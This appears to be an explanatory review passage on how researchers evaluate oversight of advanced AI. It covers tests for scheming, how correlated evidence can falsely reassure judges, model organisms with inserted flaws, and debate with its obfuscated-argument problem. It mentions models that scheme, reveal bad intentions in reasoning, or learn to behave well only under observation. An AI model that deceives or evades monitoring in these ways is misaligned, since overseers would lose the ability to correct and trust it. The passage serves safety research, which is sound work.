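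Their argument starts from tasks that lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Researchers can't put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they must use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how far the results apply. If people judge this badly, agents that learn from human approval will make the same mistakes. The training also removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they don't, much as the solver in the first example came to make mostly plausible mistakes.

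The agents may also make errors unlike any that people make. An agent might store a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes, but here a mistaken estimate could lead to the release of a dangerous model before anyone found the error.

Combining the evidence can also go wrong, even when every piece of it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each support the view that a model isn't scheming. Suppose the odds start even and each paper doubles them in the model's favour. If the papers are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on one doubtful assumption and together provide no more evidence than one paper would, the chance is still 33%. A judge that checks the papers one at a time and finds no error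 in any of them would miss this shared dependence.

Training on tasks that people can check is one proposed solution. For example, a model might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will then be good at designing new tests that reveal dishonesty. Bowkis and colleagues state three conditions for skill at such a checkable substitute to carry over to the real task:

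1. Doing well on the substitute must reliably indicate doing well on the real task.
2. This connection must survive the move from training to deployment.
3. Performance must also survive that move.

Experiments that vary only depth change the problems but keep the task the same, so they bear on the third condition but not the first. A judge could be flawless on 32-step arithmetic and still be poor at deciding whether an experiment on a small model is relevant to a large one.

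Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the second and third conditions than the first, partly because developers can keep training a model on data from its deployment. This helps only if someone can label the new data. Supervisors can't label problems too deep for them to check, so when such problems arise in deployment, the third condition becomes as hard to establish as the first.

Splitting the real task into easier questions would help if people could answer those questions reliably. But some of them will be matters of judgment on which experts disagree, such as how much weight a particular experiment deserves. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting is still worthwhile when each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they say that current methods, including debate and iterated amplification, have no satisfactory way to combine answers that are uncertain and correlated.

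The most practical response is to find problems that the supervisors can't solve but whose answers someone knows. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts supervise work that experts can grade, and having models attempt research problems that people solved only after the models' training data ends. Like fresh labels at intermediate depths, these problems test an oversight method somewhat beyond what the supervisors can do themselves, but they can't test it beyond what experts have already worked out.

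### Evidence from failures that people could see

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) argues that experience with current models is weaker evidence than it seems, even though they already do a great deal of work that nobody checks closely and developers have found and corrected many kinds of bad behaviour. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, considers current models fairly well aligned, but thinks people can still review what they do. The failures found so far were easy to confirm, often because a model stated its bad intentions in its reasoning trace. Developers have corrected such failures on the equivalent of four-step problems, where the supervisors had the right answers.

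Hubinger proposes building models with a known flaw, called model organisms, to practise finding and removing it. The builders know the right answer because they inserted the flaw, just as the location of an error is known when a program inserts it into a chain of arithmetic. In both cases, an inserted flaw may be easier to detect than one that arises by itself. Hubinger nevertheless suspects that the best evidence for a future training method will have to come from such tests, done before anyone uses the method on a system too complex to check. He also recommends interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because a more capable model may get better at behaving well under observation without getting better at hiding what it computes.

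Researchers disagree strongly about whether aligning superhuman systems is within reach. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate as an oversight method, discussed the problem with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, at a conference in August 2026. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky's opening position was that the task is beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

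Irving's optimism doesn't assume that competence on checked problems extends by itself. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists what debate would need to reward the right behaviour, including good human input, a solution to the problem of obfuscated arguments, and guarantees that training explores enough of the possible strategies. If these were met, continued training during deployment would be enough only where single mistakes are not very harmful.

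In online comments, Irving argues that debate's answers can be trustworthy only if checking the full tree of claims would also give a good answer, even with some errors in the tree. If people are biased in the same direction on many of the claims at the bottom, the full tree gives a bad answer, and even a perfectly trained debate will reproduce it. Some procedures may tolerate certain kinds of systematic error, but Irving is particularly worried about automated safety research, because people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

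He also thinks most oversight experiments since the original debate studies have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, so their failure to find the problem is little evidence that it is absent. He wants more experiments with human participants, and question sets designed to elicit such arguments.
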